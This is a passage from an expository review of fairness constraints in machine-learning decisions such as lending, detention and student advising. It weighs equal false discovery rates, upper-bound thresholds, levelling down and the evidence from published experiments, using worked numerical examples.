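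The formula greatly overstates how large the majority must be. In population 3, *c* is 0.3 and *t* is about 0.44, and even with the most favourable choice of δ₁, the formula requires group 0 to make up 99.6% of the population. Yet the upper-bound threshold is already optimal there, with group 0 at only 91%. The theorem establishes that the problem exists for some populations, but a designer has to calculate the best rule directly to find out whether it affects a particular one.

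The theorem also requires the minority to be the better-qualified group. When the minority has the lower base rate and the lower precision, a lender that is reluctant to change its decisions about the majority will raise the minority's threshold instead, as in population 2. The minority then gets fewer loans, but its strongest applicants still receive them.

Both papers assume the decision-maker knows each person's true probability of a positive outcome, may use group membership, and must make the FDRs exactly equal. They also assume it cares only about its own gains and losses and can select any number of people. Baumann and colleagues also assume that the groups are very large and that scores vary continuously over the whole range from 0 to 1, whereas Zeng and colleagues allow ties.

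The freedom to choose how many people to select matters most. If a university has a fixed number of places, the formula for the total gain implies that it should choose the highest common precision that still lets it fill them. When places are scarce, that precision is above both base rates, so the university uses ordinary thresholds. Upper-bound thresholds are therefore a danger mainly where selection is common, as with routine loans or a court that detains most defendants.

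There is little evidence about how often real data fail the condition. Zeng and colleagues tested 27 labels in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and only one, "young", failed it. They weighted both kinds of mistake equally, so the result is weak evidence about a lender or court that strongly prefers to select.

### Requiring equal false omission rates too

A designer who wants negative predictions, as well as positive ones, to be equally reliable across groups must also equalise false omission rates. Baumann and colleagues prove that, barring coincidences, the best rule then no longer selects people strictly in order of score in any group but one. For a given precision, a group's false omission rate depends only on how many of its members the lender selects. Ordinary thresholds usually leave one group with a lower rate than the other. To raise that rate, the lender must select fewer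 people from the group while keeping the average score of those selected the same, which means refusing some good candidates while approving weaker ones. One way is to toss a coin for each person above a threshold.

The lending example is very nearly one of the coincidences. After the lender approves the extra 55 people in group A, the false omission rates are 22.6% and 22.9%, and changing one or two more decisions would make them equal.

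Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, find the best rule when there are finitely many scores, as in most real scoring systems. On FICO credit scores for white and black borrowers, a single threshold gives precisions of 91% and 79% and false omission rates of 20% and 13%. The best rule that equalises both rates has a precision of 91% and a false omission rate of 23%, and accuracy falls from 88.2% to 86.8%. The lender can use an ordinary threshold for black borrowers but needs a partly random rule for white borrowers.

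On the COMPAS scores, the best rule likewise selects every black defendant with a score of 5 or more, but no threshold gives the required rates for white defendants. Benger and Ligett consider only rules whose precision is at least as high as their false omission rate, and so above every group's base rate. These rules therefore do not single out the best candidates for rejection. But two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions, and a person with a high score can be rejected while someone with a lower score is selected.

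### Can a designer forbid such rules?

The definition of equal FDRs does not require a designer to accept an upper-bound threshold. Jiang and Dobriban, for example, build their classifiers only from mixtures of ordinary thresholds, so a higher score never means a lower chance of selection. They report that ordinary thresholds can achieve the optimum for a broad family of constraints on ratios, but Zeng and colleagues' second theorem shows that equal FDRs belong to that family only under further conditions. The meta-algorithm of Celis and colleagues has no safeguard against giving people with higher scores a lower chance of selection.

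Forbidding these rules reduces the lender's gain by an amount that can be calculated from the distributions in population 3. The last column shows the lender's gain on a scale where the unconstrained gain is 100.

| Rule | Group 0 selected | Group 1 selected | Precision in groups 0 and 1 | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 65% | 92% | 51% and 63% | 100 |
| Equal FDRs, any rule | 53% | 88% | 56% and 56% | 93 |
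| Equal FDRs, ordinary thresholds only | 41% | 100% | 60% and 60% | 90 |
| FDRs within six points, ordinary thresholds only | 57% | 100% | 54% and 60% | 99 |

If the designer insists on both exact equality and ordinary thresholds, the lender approves everyone in group 1 and raises group 0's threshold to 0.44. The lender's gain falls by only about three more points, but group 0's applicants lose more. For every 1,000 people in group 0, there are 100 in group 1. Among these 1,100 people, requiring ordinary thresholds saves the loans of the 12 best applicants in group 1 and takes away about 120 loans in group 0, the group with the lower base rate. About 40% of those 120 people would have repaid, which was enough to make their loans profitable.

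*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the upper-bound result as a tension between group fairness and individual fairness. In population 3, the tension comes almost entirely from requiring the FDRs to be exactly equal. Allowing them to differ by six percentage points removes the incentive to reject any group's best candidates, and costs the lender about 1% of its gain. Capping the FDR in each group would also remove this incentive.

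An upper-bound threshold is hard to defend as a correction for bias. *Reranking individuals* (2024) argues that changing the order of people within a group makes sense only if there is some bias within the group, for instance if the scores underrate certain members. Many methods reorder people without assuming any such bias. An upper-bound threshold is a particularly clear case, because the theorem behind it assumes that every score is correct, so a lender using one knowingly rejects its best applicants.

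*On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (2023) offers some evidence that protecting the order within groups can involve little loss. It gives an efficient algorithm that changes a calibrated classifier as little as possible so that no group's members are treated unfairly relative to one another. Predictions became slightly coarser and shortlists slightly longer, which burdens the employer rather than the applicants. But the method does not also require equal FDRs, and the paper leaves for later research the interaction between within-group and group fairness, which is the source of the loss in population 3.

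## What do experiments show about the size of the harm?

In experiments, making selection rates more equal lowered accuracy by anywhere from nothing measurable to about 16 percentage points. Less evidence exists about false discovery rates (FDRs), because most studies report overall accuracy and the gap between groups, but not the errors in each group. A few publish enough detail to calculate each group's FDR.

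### One method on eight prediction tasks

In September 2026, Narla published *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which applies Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to eight prediction tasks. This method sets separate thresholds for each group. Narla used two or three types of model per task, for 21 task-model combinations in all, and measured the difference in selection rates between the most and least favoured groups.

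Fourteen combinations started with a gap of more than 20 points. The constraint narrowed nine of these gaps and widened five. Four combinations started with a gap below five points, and the constraint widened three of these gaps by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. The two larger increases were in business loans, where the groups were types of business.

Tiny groups explain four of the five failures among the large gaps. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The measure compares the two most extreme groups, however small they are. For two models, the gap after the constraint was 71.4 points, or five-sevenths, which a group of seven can easily produce. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed the gap for every model on both COMPAS and census income.

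The fifth failure occurred with a random forest that predicted the maths results of 395 students. The model had memorised its training data, so thresholds that equalised selection rates on that data widened the gap for new students from 23.5 to 36.3 points. When Narla set the thresholds on data held out from training, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. A similar failure on healthcare data also disappeared. For the other types of model, held-out data gave smaller improvements than training data did.

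The table shows the accuracy lost in the five tasks where Narla could calculate it. The gaps for COMPAS and census income exclude groups with fewer than 30 members.

| Task | Selection-rate gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 33–34 points | 1 point | 1, 15 and 16 points |
| Healthcare use | 7–9 points | 1 point for two models, 25 for the third | 7–13 points |
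| Maths results | 21–24 points | 1, 22 and 36 points | 8 points for two models |
| COMPAS | 20–39 points | 16–20 points | 3.5 points at most |
| Census income | 28–30 points | 8–18 points | 3.5 points at most |

On the law school data, all three models nearly closed the gap, but the random forest lost one point of accuracy while the others lost about 15. Removing a large disparity therefore does not always require a large loss of accuracy.

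The constraint may not have caused all of these losses. The original models used the default threshold, while ThresholdOptimizer was set to maximize balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy among people with positive outcomes and accuracy among people with negative outcomes. If positive outcomes are rare, this change alone can make a model select many more people. Narla did not test unconstrained models with thresholds chosen to maximize balanced accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

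Disparate impact and false discovery rate constraints can together produce many false discoveries. In data from the lender Lending Club, the models predict default, so being selected is a burden. Before the constraints were applied, one model flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of those flagged must have been false discoveries.

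### Errors by group in a student warning system

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections on a model that predicts whether new students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. The college gets its predictions from a vendor's platform and cannot change the model, so the researchers built a replica from the college's records and tested it on 42,138 students. A positive prediction means the student is likely to succeed, and advisers contact only the other students, so a false discovery is a struggling student who gets no call from an adviser.

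One correction treated the smaller group, international students, as the disadvantaged one, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their false positive rate from 0.563 to 0.773. As a result, the system flagged only 23% of the international students who went on to struggle, down from 44%.

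When the researchers set this method to favour the group with the lower selection rate, it had no effect. A second method had also favoured the wrong group. After the same correction, it narrowed the gap from 16.1 points to 8.6, but the false positive rate for domestic students rose from 0.438 to 0.499.

McConvey and colleagues do not report FDRs, but three of the rates they do report are enough to calculate them:

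- base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)
- FDR = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate / selection rate

For international students before the correction, the base rate is (0.916 − 0.563) / (0.981 − 0.563) = 84.4%, and the FDR is 0.156 × 0.563 / 0.916 = 9.6%. The table shows the same calculation for the misdirected correction and for another method that pushed every group's selection rate towards 50%.

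| Group and correction | Selection rate | False positive rate | FDR | Within-group error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, none | 76% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| International, none | 92% | 56% | 10% | 10% |
| International, misdirected correction | 96% | 77% | 13% | 13% |
| Domestic, rates near 50% | 47% | 16% | 12% | 30% |
| International, rates near 50% | 44% | 9% | 3% | 44% |

The misdirected correction raised the false positive rate by 21 points but the false discovery rate by only three. Most international students succeed, so the extra false positives are a large share of those who struggle but a small share of those predicted to succeed. The harm was still considerable, since about 580 of the 706 students the correction removed from the advisers' list did not complete their programmes.

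Pushing selection rates towards 50% had the opposite effect. Both FDRs fell, but the error rate for international students more than quadrupled, a harm that FDR alone would miss. The system now flagged over half of these students, and about three-quarters of those it flagged would have succeeded. The target selection rate caused most of this increase. When 84% of a group would succeed and the system selects only 44%, the error rate is at least 40%, even if the system can predict perfectly who will succeed.

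A different correction, meant to equalize true positive rates between women and men, cut the gap in those rates from 3.5 points to 0.3. But the false discovery rate rose from 14% to 19% for women and from 16% to 25% for men, so the difference between the groups on that measure grew.

### The loss when places are limited

The corrections in these examples changed both how many people the model selected and which people it selected. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, separated these effects by fixing the total number selected. A university with 500 places, for example, can admit one more applicant from one group only by admitting one fewer from another. The researchers measured the drop in precision across all selections, averaged over selection rates from 1% to 100%.

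| Data | Precision lost, equal selection rates | Precision lost, equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| COMPAS | 2.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Dutch census | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Law school | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| CelebA (faces) | 6.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Fitzpatrick17K (skin conditions) | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |

The average loss of precision is small on most of these data sets. But the average includes very high selection rates, where almost everyone is selected under any rule, so precision can fall only slightly. On four of the six data sets, including Adult and COMPAS, the largest losses came at low selection rates, which are common in hiring and university admissions.

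Goethals and colleagues also altered the Adult data to find out what affects the loss. It shrank when base rates were closer together and when the model was worse for everyone, since a poor model has less precision to lose. It grew when the model was worse only for the disadvantaged group. It also shrank when that group was smaller, because fewer decisions had to change. The overall loss may therefore be low even when the loss within a small group is large.

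The lending example shows that a small fall in overall precision can hide a larger change within one group. The lender originally makes 900 loans, 600 in group A and 300 in group B, and 78.9% of the borrowers repay. If it must make 450 loans in each group, it replaces 150 people in group A who score 0.7 with 150 in group B who score 0.4. Overall precision falls by five points, to 73.9%. Group A's FDR falls from 20% to 16.7%, while group B's rises from 23.3% to 35.6%. Goethals and colleagues do not report precision by group, so we cannot tell from their results whether real data follow this pattern.

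### Who gains and who loses

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effects on each group separately. They applied eight methods to 32 tasks, using data on income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare, and ran each combination 20 times. The group that usually gets fewer favourable predictions was selected more often in 64% of the 256 combinations and less often in 3%. The other group was selected less often in 52% and more often in 7%.

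In these data, the usual result was a transfer from one group to the other rather than levelling down, which leaves nobody better off. The average changes were modest. Under reweighing, for example, the selection rate rose from 34.8% to 38.5% in the disadvantaged group and fell from 48.9% to 44.6% in the other.

The disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose from 60.5% to 66.1%, and its false positive rate rose from 22.9% to 26.7%. The false positive rate rose by a larger proportion, which suggests a slightly higher FDR for this group. The figures for the other group suggest a slightly lower FDR. This fits the theorems on precision, but it is weak evidence because the figures are averages over very different tasks.

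Chen and colleagues also applied the best-performing method only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the other group lost nothing, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The overall selection rate rose by only about one point, so an organisation with a little spare capacity could do this without taking selections away from anyone.

Earlier studies of medicine and images found more levelling down. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction* (2021), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah penalised models for giving groups different distributions of predictions, and performance within groups got worse on several measures in nearly every case. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues compared nine methods in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) and found that the methods that equalised performance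 did so by making it worse for every group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), with the largest drop in the group that had been best off. These findings concern measures such as error rates and the ability to rank patients by risk, so they do not show what happened to FDRs.

Later work suggests that some of the losses on images were avoidable. Because image models often memorise their training data, Delaney and colleagues set thresholds on held-out photographs from CelebA. For labels that depend on gender, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 26.4 points to 3.9, while accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 85.8%. For inconsistently labelled attributes, the gap fell from 21.9 points to 2.4, and accuracy again fell by less than one point.

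Levelling down can also happen in a system in public use. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta adjusts its bids for housing ads so that the mix of people who see an ad is close to the mix of people eligible to see it. The settlement calls the mismatch between the two the variance. If women are half of the eligible audience but receive 60% of the views, the variance is 10%. Meta must keep the variance by gender at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads with more than 1,000 views. It also applies the system to ads for jobs and credit.

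In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran pairs of identical ads with and without Meta's adjustment. The adjustment reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Because the settlement counts views rather than people, Meta could improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same users. Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler approach that splits the advertiser's budget between groups. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so balancing delivery did not require this loss of reach.

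### Constraints on the FDR itself

Delaney and colleagues compare both kinds of constraint on the same COMPAS model, which few studies do. The model had to infer each defendant's race, and the researchers set its thresholds on the training data.

| Constraint | Target in training | Result on new data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact ratio | At least 0.975 | Rose from 0.67 to 0.74 | Fell from 66.1% to 60.5% |
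| Difference in selection rates | Below 2.5 points | Fell from 14.9 to 9.7 points | Fell from 66.1% to 62.1% |
| Difference in precision | Below 2.5 points | Fell from 7.0 to 6.7 points | Rose from 66.1% to 66.3% |

The disparate impact constraint lowered accuracy by more than five points and still left the ratio below four-fifths. The precision constraint, which Delaney and colleagues list as a difference in acceptance rates, did not lower accuracy but had almost no effect. They say most of the measures were unstable because the test data contained only about 350 people in the smallest of the three racial groups.

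This result therefore does not show that FDRs can be equalized without losing accuracy. The tests by Zeng and colleagues are better evidence that the loss can be small, because separate thresholds narrowed precision gaps while barely reducing accuracy.

Constraints on other error rates can also change precision. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares models before and after a correction for unequal error rates between two racial groups. Precision fell in several types of model for urinary tract infections, but performance barely changed for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The precision figures are for all patients together, so precision could have fallen more in one group than it did overall.

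### Gaps and overall accuracy can mislead

A study that reports only overall accuracy and the gap between groups can miss most of the harm. If the lender in the example equalises selection rates at 60%, overall accuracy falls by three points, while group B's FDR rises by 18 points. In the meta-algorithm's test on the Adult data, accuracy was 77% even when about three-quarters of the positive predictions in one group were wrong.

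In *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Lin and Booth (2026) test a method that estimates each person's group from other features. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8% while the measured gap fell from 17.1 points to 13.2. On the Adult data, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.7% and the gap from 8.9 points to 5.8, which they describe as "near zero". They measured the second gap between estimated groups, so it is not strictly comparable with the first.

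These overall accuracy figures are encouraging, but readers cannot tell from them whether either group's FDR rose. Researchers could fix this most simply by publishing the four cells of each group's confusion matrix, before and after the constraint, so that readers could calculate every measure themselves.

### How uncertain is a group's FDR?

Even a study that reports each group's FDR may have too few people to measure it well. The usual 95% margin of error is about:

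1.96 × √(FDR × (1 − FDR) / number selected)

If 30 people are selected and six are false discoveries, the FDR is 20% and the margin of error is 14 points. The formula for that margin is rough for such a small number, and a more accurate interval runs from about 10% to 37%. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is 20 points.

A selection rate is easier to measure than an FDR because it uses data from everyone in the group. If the 30 people came from a group of 100, the margin of error for the selection rate would be nine percentage points. When both groups' FDRs are near 20%, a researcher needs about 490 selected people in each group to measure the difference to within five points. At a selection rate of 10%, the researcher would have to test about 4,900 people per group. If the counts in the lending example came from a sample, the margin of error for the difference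 in FDR would be nearly six points, so chance could easily explain the 3.3-point gap.

The test set in the student data had 42 students of unknown gender, a category that combines non-binary students with those whose gender was not recorded. The published rates imply that the model predicted success for 19 of them and was wrong about seven, an FDR of 37% with a margin of error of about 22 points. After one correction, the model predicted success for 23 and was wrong about ten, which raised the FDR to 43%. A net change of four predictions is too small to show whether the correction would harm such students elsewhere.

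Comparing many groups makes the problem worse when a study reports the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Chance alone tends to widen that gap, and the smallest groups are the most likely to be at the extremes, as on the COMPAS data. Leaving small groups out gives a steadier figure but also removes the people about whom least is known. Reporting their rates separately, with margins of error, is better.

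Chen and colleagues tested for statistical significance across 20 random splits of each data set, and one data set contains only 1,000 people. Because the splits reuse the same people, a significant result shows that a change is repeatable on that data set, which is weaker than showing that it would hold for a new population.

### Thresholds set on the wrong data

Like Narla's random forests, the models Delaney and colleagues trained met a constraint in training but failed on new people. They used Fairlearn to equalise true positive rates between women and men in data on heart attack patients, but the gap on new patients was 11.8 points. It was 2.9 points when they set thresholds on held-out data.

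Setting thresholds on the test data makes a method look better than it is. With 30 selected people per group, a researcher can often find thresholds that make the false discovery rates match in the sample, although the true rates may be many points apart.

A study that sets FDR thresholds on its test data uses outcomes that no real decision-maker would have when setting them. This is a smaller problem for selection rates because, as Goethals and colleagues point out, a designer can equalise them on the test set without using any outcomes.

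## Does a higher error rate within a group count against a constraint?

A higher error rate counts most heavily against a constraint when nobody gains from the extra mistakes. If the lender in the example reaches a disparate impact ratio of 0.8 by cutting group A's approvals, it refuses 225 more people, about 158 of whom would have repaid, and group B gets no additional loans. If it instead approves 180 more people in group B, that group's error rate rises too, but 72 of them get loans that they repay.

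### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers call the complaint about the cuts in group A the levelling-down objection. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, directs it at people who think that inequality is bad in itself. If they are right, removing an inequality always makes things better in one way. Blinding everyone who can see would then be in one way an improvement, although it would help nobody. The objection is that there is nothing good about such a change.

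Most egalitarians agree that blinding people would be wrong. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He still would not blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters. Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory can be wrong about what makes an outcome better even if its overall verdicts are right. In the 1997 paper, Parfit finds the objection forceful but not decisive.

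Parfit also describes two views that avoid it. The first holds that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others brought down. The second, which he calls the priority view, holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and that inequality in itself doesn't matter.

Temkin's answer relies on weighing equality against other goods, which a strict fairness constraint does not allow. An algorithm that must equalise two rates has to do so however much accuracy is lost. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "strict egalitarianism by default", because designers usually adopt it without meaning to.

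Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The designer can move some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point this reduces accuracy too much. The designer can still close the remaining gap by moving white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which misses more of their cancers and helps no Black patient. An algorithm that equalises the rates with as few mistakes as possible will tend to do both, because reversing uncertain decisions adds the fewest mistakes, and both groups have uncertain cases.

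Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from Fairlearn and AIF360 and found the same pattern, in which one group gained and the other lost. The losses amount to levelling down if the gains could have been made without them. Flagging one patient's cancer risk takes nothing from another patient, unless scans are scarce. When the number of places is fixed, one group can gain only if another loses, so the levelling-down objection is much weaker.

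Levelling down can also serve a further purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a county in Oregon that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered same-sex marriage. They contrast this with Jackson, Mississippi, which also treated everyone equally but for the opposite reason, closing its public swimming pools rather than integrating them. A fairness constraint has no further purpose unless its designer can name one.

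With false discovery rates (FDRs), even who is worse off depends on the measure used. If the lender equalises the rates by approving 55 more people in group A, group A's FDR rises and group B's doesn't fall. This is levelling down as measured by the FDR, but more people in group A get loans.

### Who bears the errors?

The within-group error rate gives every mistake the same weight, regardless of whom it harms. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann and colleagues separate the decision-maker's goal from the benefit or harm to the person affected, and they assign a value to that benefit or harm for each cell of the confusion matrix. This distinction matters for the 180 additional selections in group B.

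| Selection means | 72 people with a positive outcome | 108 people with a negative outcome | Does group B gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan | Get a loan and repay it | Default | Only if defaults do limited harm |
| Treatment | Get treatment they need | Get needless treatment | Yes, if the illness is much worse than the treatment |
| Detention | Lose their liberty; would have reoffended | Lose their liberty needlessly | No |

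Suppose a default harms a borrower *h* times as much as a repaid loan helps one. The additional loans benefit group B overall only if 72 is greater than 108*h*, so *h* must be below two-thirds. But the lender could profit from the same loans even if the defaults ruined the borrowers. If it earns 7 on each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default, it makes 72 × 7 − 108 × 3 = 180. Conversely, a constraint that reduces the lender's profit may do its borrowers no harm.

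Mittelstadt and colleagues consider a missed case much worse than a false alarm in cancer screening, so a higher FDR may be acceptable there. But they cite evidence that overtreatment, including surgery, after breast screening has caused significant harm.

Detention is the clearest case against counting only mistakes. Detaining 180 more people in group B adds fewer mistakes than releasing 225 in group A, so an algorithm that minimises mistakes would detain the extra people, although no defendant gains from it. The public may gain, since 72 of the 180 would have reoffended, but that is a reason to detain more people, not to make the groups equal.

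### If the recorded outcomes are biased

The best defence of a constraint that seems to increase errors is that the records are wrong. Suppose the scores in the example predict whether supervisors will judge a worker successful, and the supervisors underrate group B. They rate 40% of the group's members with a score of 0.4 as successful, but 60% actually are. An employer that must reach a ratio of 0.8 hires 180 of these members.

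| Group B | According to the ratings | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 180 extra hires | 108 | 72 |
| Change in mistakes | 36 more | 36 fewer |
| FDR after the change | 37.1% | 29.6% |
| Within-group error rate | Rises from 23% to 26.6% | Falls from 29% to 25.4% |

The same supervisors judge the new hires, so the employer sees only the figures based on the ratings. An FDR constraint based on those figures would push the employer to turn away people who are in fact succeeding.

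Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, tested this kind of error by treating FICO credit scores as the truth and lowering the recorded repayment rates of black borrowers. Even a fairly small bias led an unconstrained lender to refuse every black applicant. All the fairness constraints they tried prevented this. On the Adult and German credit data, constrained classifiers trained on biased outcomes were sometimes more accurate than unconstrained ones. However, Liao and Naghizadeh prove that under demographic parity, this kind of bias still raises the thresholds for both groups, so the lender approves too few people in each.

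Biased outcomes in the training data may also affect fairness more than underrepresentation does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that changing a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones affected fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data.

The strength of this defence depends on the size of the bias. In the example, the extra hires reduce mistakes only if more than half of the people with a score of 0.4 really succeed. If 45% do, the ratings are still biased, but the constraint adds 18 mistakes. If 60% do, the employer would make the fewest mistakes by hiring all 300 people with that score. Both groups' selection rates would then be 60%, but only by coincidence. To show how biased the ratings are, the employer would need an independent measure of performance, such as sales.

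Yeom and Tschantz (2018) show in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* that the unavoidable error under demographic parity depends on the gap between the groups' true success rates, not the recorded ones. Correcting the ratings in the example narrows the measured gap from 19 points to 13, so the minimum sum of the two groups' error rates falls from 19% to 13%.

Yeom and Tschantz propose a less demanding test, which accepts a gap in selection rates if it is no larger than the true gap in outcomes. The employer's original gap of 30 points fails this test whether the true gap is 19 points, as the ratings imply, or 13. The gap of 12 points at a ratio of 0.8 passes in both cases. This gives the constraint some support even if nobody knows the size of the bias. But the test is open to dispute, because a Bayes-optimal classifier with correct scores can fail it, as the lender's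 original rule does.

### Effects over time

A mistaken approval can also affect the borrower later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) models a bank whose customers' credit scores rise when they repay, and finds that constraints such as demographic parity can lower the disadvantaged group's scores.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. The lender's original 300 loans in group B raise the group's average score by 4.5 points. With the 180 additional loans, the average instead falls by 2.7 points, so the group ends up worse off than if the lender had approved nobody in it.

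A constraint's effect on borrowers' credit scores depends on whom the lender was already approving. With these figures, a loan raises a borrower's expected credit score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the lender had been approving only people with a 90% chance of repaying, a constraint that made it approve some with a 70% chance would raise the newly approved borrowers' scores by five points on average.

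Later work has found longer-run benefits. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated lending using about 300,000 TransUnion credit scores. Without a constraint, the advantaged group became much better off while the disadvantaged group stagnated. Demographic parity harmed the advantaged group for a time, but both groups and the lender ended up better off.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, identify when a fairer policy can benefit both a lender and the worst-off group. They consider a lender that gives some weight to that group's interests and never lowers any group's acceptance rate. A large enough weight benefits both if borderline-profitable applicants become less costly to the lender when accepted than when rejected. If the policy may also lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, the lender's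 gain on one group must exceed its loss on the other.

Valdrighi and colleagues also show that accuracy can improve because people have become worse off. Refusing someone with a 40% chance of repaying is a mistake 40% of the time, but only 10% of the time after a default has cut that chance to 10%. A falling error rate within a group may therefore be a sign of harm. These results all depend on assumptions about how much a loan changes a borrower's prospects, so a lender should measure that effect before relying on them.

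### Alternatives to equal rates

Some alternatives are meant to improve the worse-off group's position without requiring equality. The table shows three of them applied to group B in the lending example. None of them changes the decisions about group A.

| Rule | Selection rate, B | FDR, B | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30% | 23.3% | 23% |
| Selection rate of at least 48% in every group | 48% | 37.1% | 26.6% |
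| Precision of at least 80% in every group | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| Lowest possible error rate for the worst group | 30% | 23.3% | 23% |
| Better data on people in B with a score of 0.4 | 42% | 16.7% | 11% |

**Minimum levels.** A limit on the gap between groups allows levelling down. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet the terms of its settlement on housing ads by reducing the exposure of the group that sees them most. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that every group should instead reach a minimum selection rate, precision or true positive rate. Lowering one group's rate never helps to meet such a requirement. When they raised the minimum selection rate on the Adult data, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Reaching parity this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. Raising women's rate only to the level it would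 reach under demographic parity, and leaving men's unchanged, reduced accuracy less. These results are for training data and may not fully hold for new people.

However, a minimum for precision can reduce access. To reach 80% precision in group B, the lender has to cut that group's approvals by a third. No rule based on the example's scores can give group B both a selection rate of 48% and a precision of 80%. Someone also has to choose the minimum, and any inequality above it is allowed. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this choice as an advantage because it makes designers discuss which harms are acceptable. Their method uses a separate threshold for each group, which limits its use in hiring and lending.

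Another minimum is each group's position before the constraint. Baumann suggests combining equality with such a baseline to rule out levelling down. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) similarly requires that no group's risk of error exceed its risk under the original model. If the original model is Bayes-optimal, this requirement forbids almost any change, including the 180 loans in group B. A baseline for access or welfare would leave more room for improvement than one for errors.

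A designer can also choose the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. This resembles John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. This choice changes nothing in the lending example, because the original rule already gives each group its lowest possible error rate, even though it approves half as many people in group B. The group with the highest error rate may be the hardest to predict, and need not be the worst off in any other way. Applied strictly, the principle would also require raising one group's error rate from 5% to 22% to lower another's from 23% to 22.9%. Giving the worst-off group extra weight, as in Parfit's priority view, avoids this, but someone has to choose the weight.

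Reich (2021) recommends collecting more information about the group with the lower base rate in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*. Reich proves that such a group can match the other's true positive rate only if it is over-represented among those approved, relative to its share of people who would repay, or if its predictions are more accurate. If the lender could tell which people in group B with a score of 0.4 would repay, the approval rate among the group's good borrowers would rise from 59% to 90%, and its FDR would fall. Better data is the only option in the table that improves all three measures.

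The information may be expensive, intrusive or impossible to get. It can also reduce access to loans if the lender's standards are low. A lender that had been approving everyone with a score of 0.4 would use the same information to refuse 180 of them, all of whom would have defaulted. Baumann and colleagues note that better data does not remove inequalities in society, so some conflict between equality and a group's interests may remain. And if the recorded outcomes are biased, more information about applicants may only help the model reproduce the bias more accurately.

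**A less discriminatory model.** When several models are equally accurate, a designer can choose the one with the smallest disparity, and US law already encourages searching for it. This choice doesn't reduce overall accuracy, but it can shift errors from one group to another. A model that makes 20 fewer mistakes in group A and 20 more in group B is as accurate overall as the original. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that picking the most accurate model below some limit on disparity would probably level down, just as a constraint does. Yang and colleagues show that even the best group-blind rule can lower both groups' selection rates. The designer should therefore look for a model that selects more of group B without selecting fewer of group A, and confirm the result on new data, because when many models are compared, some of the best one's advantage will be due to chance.
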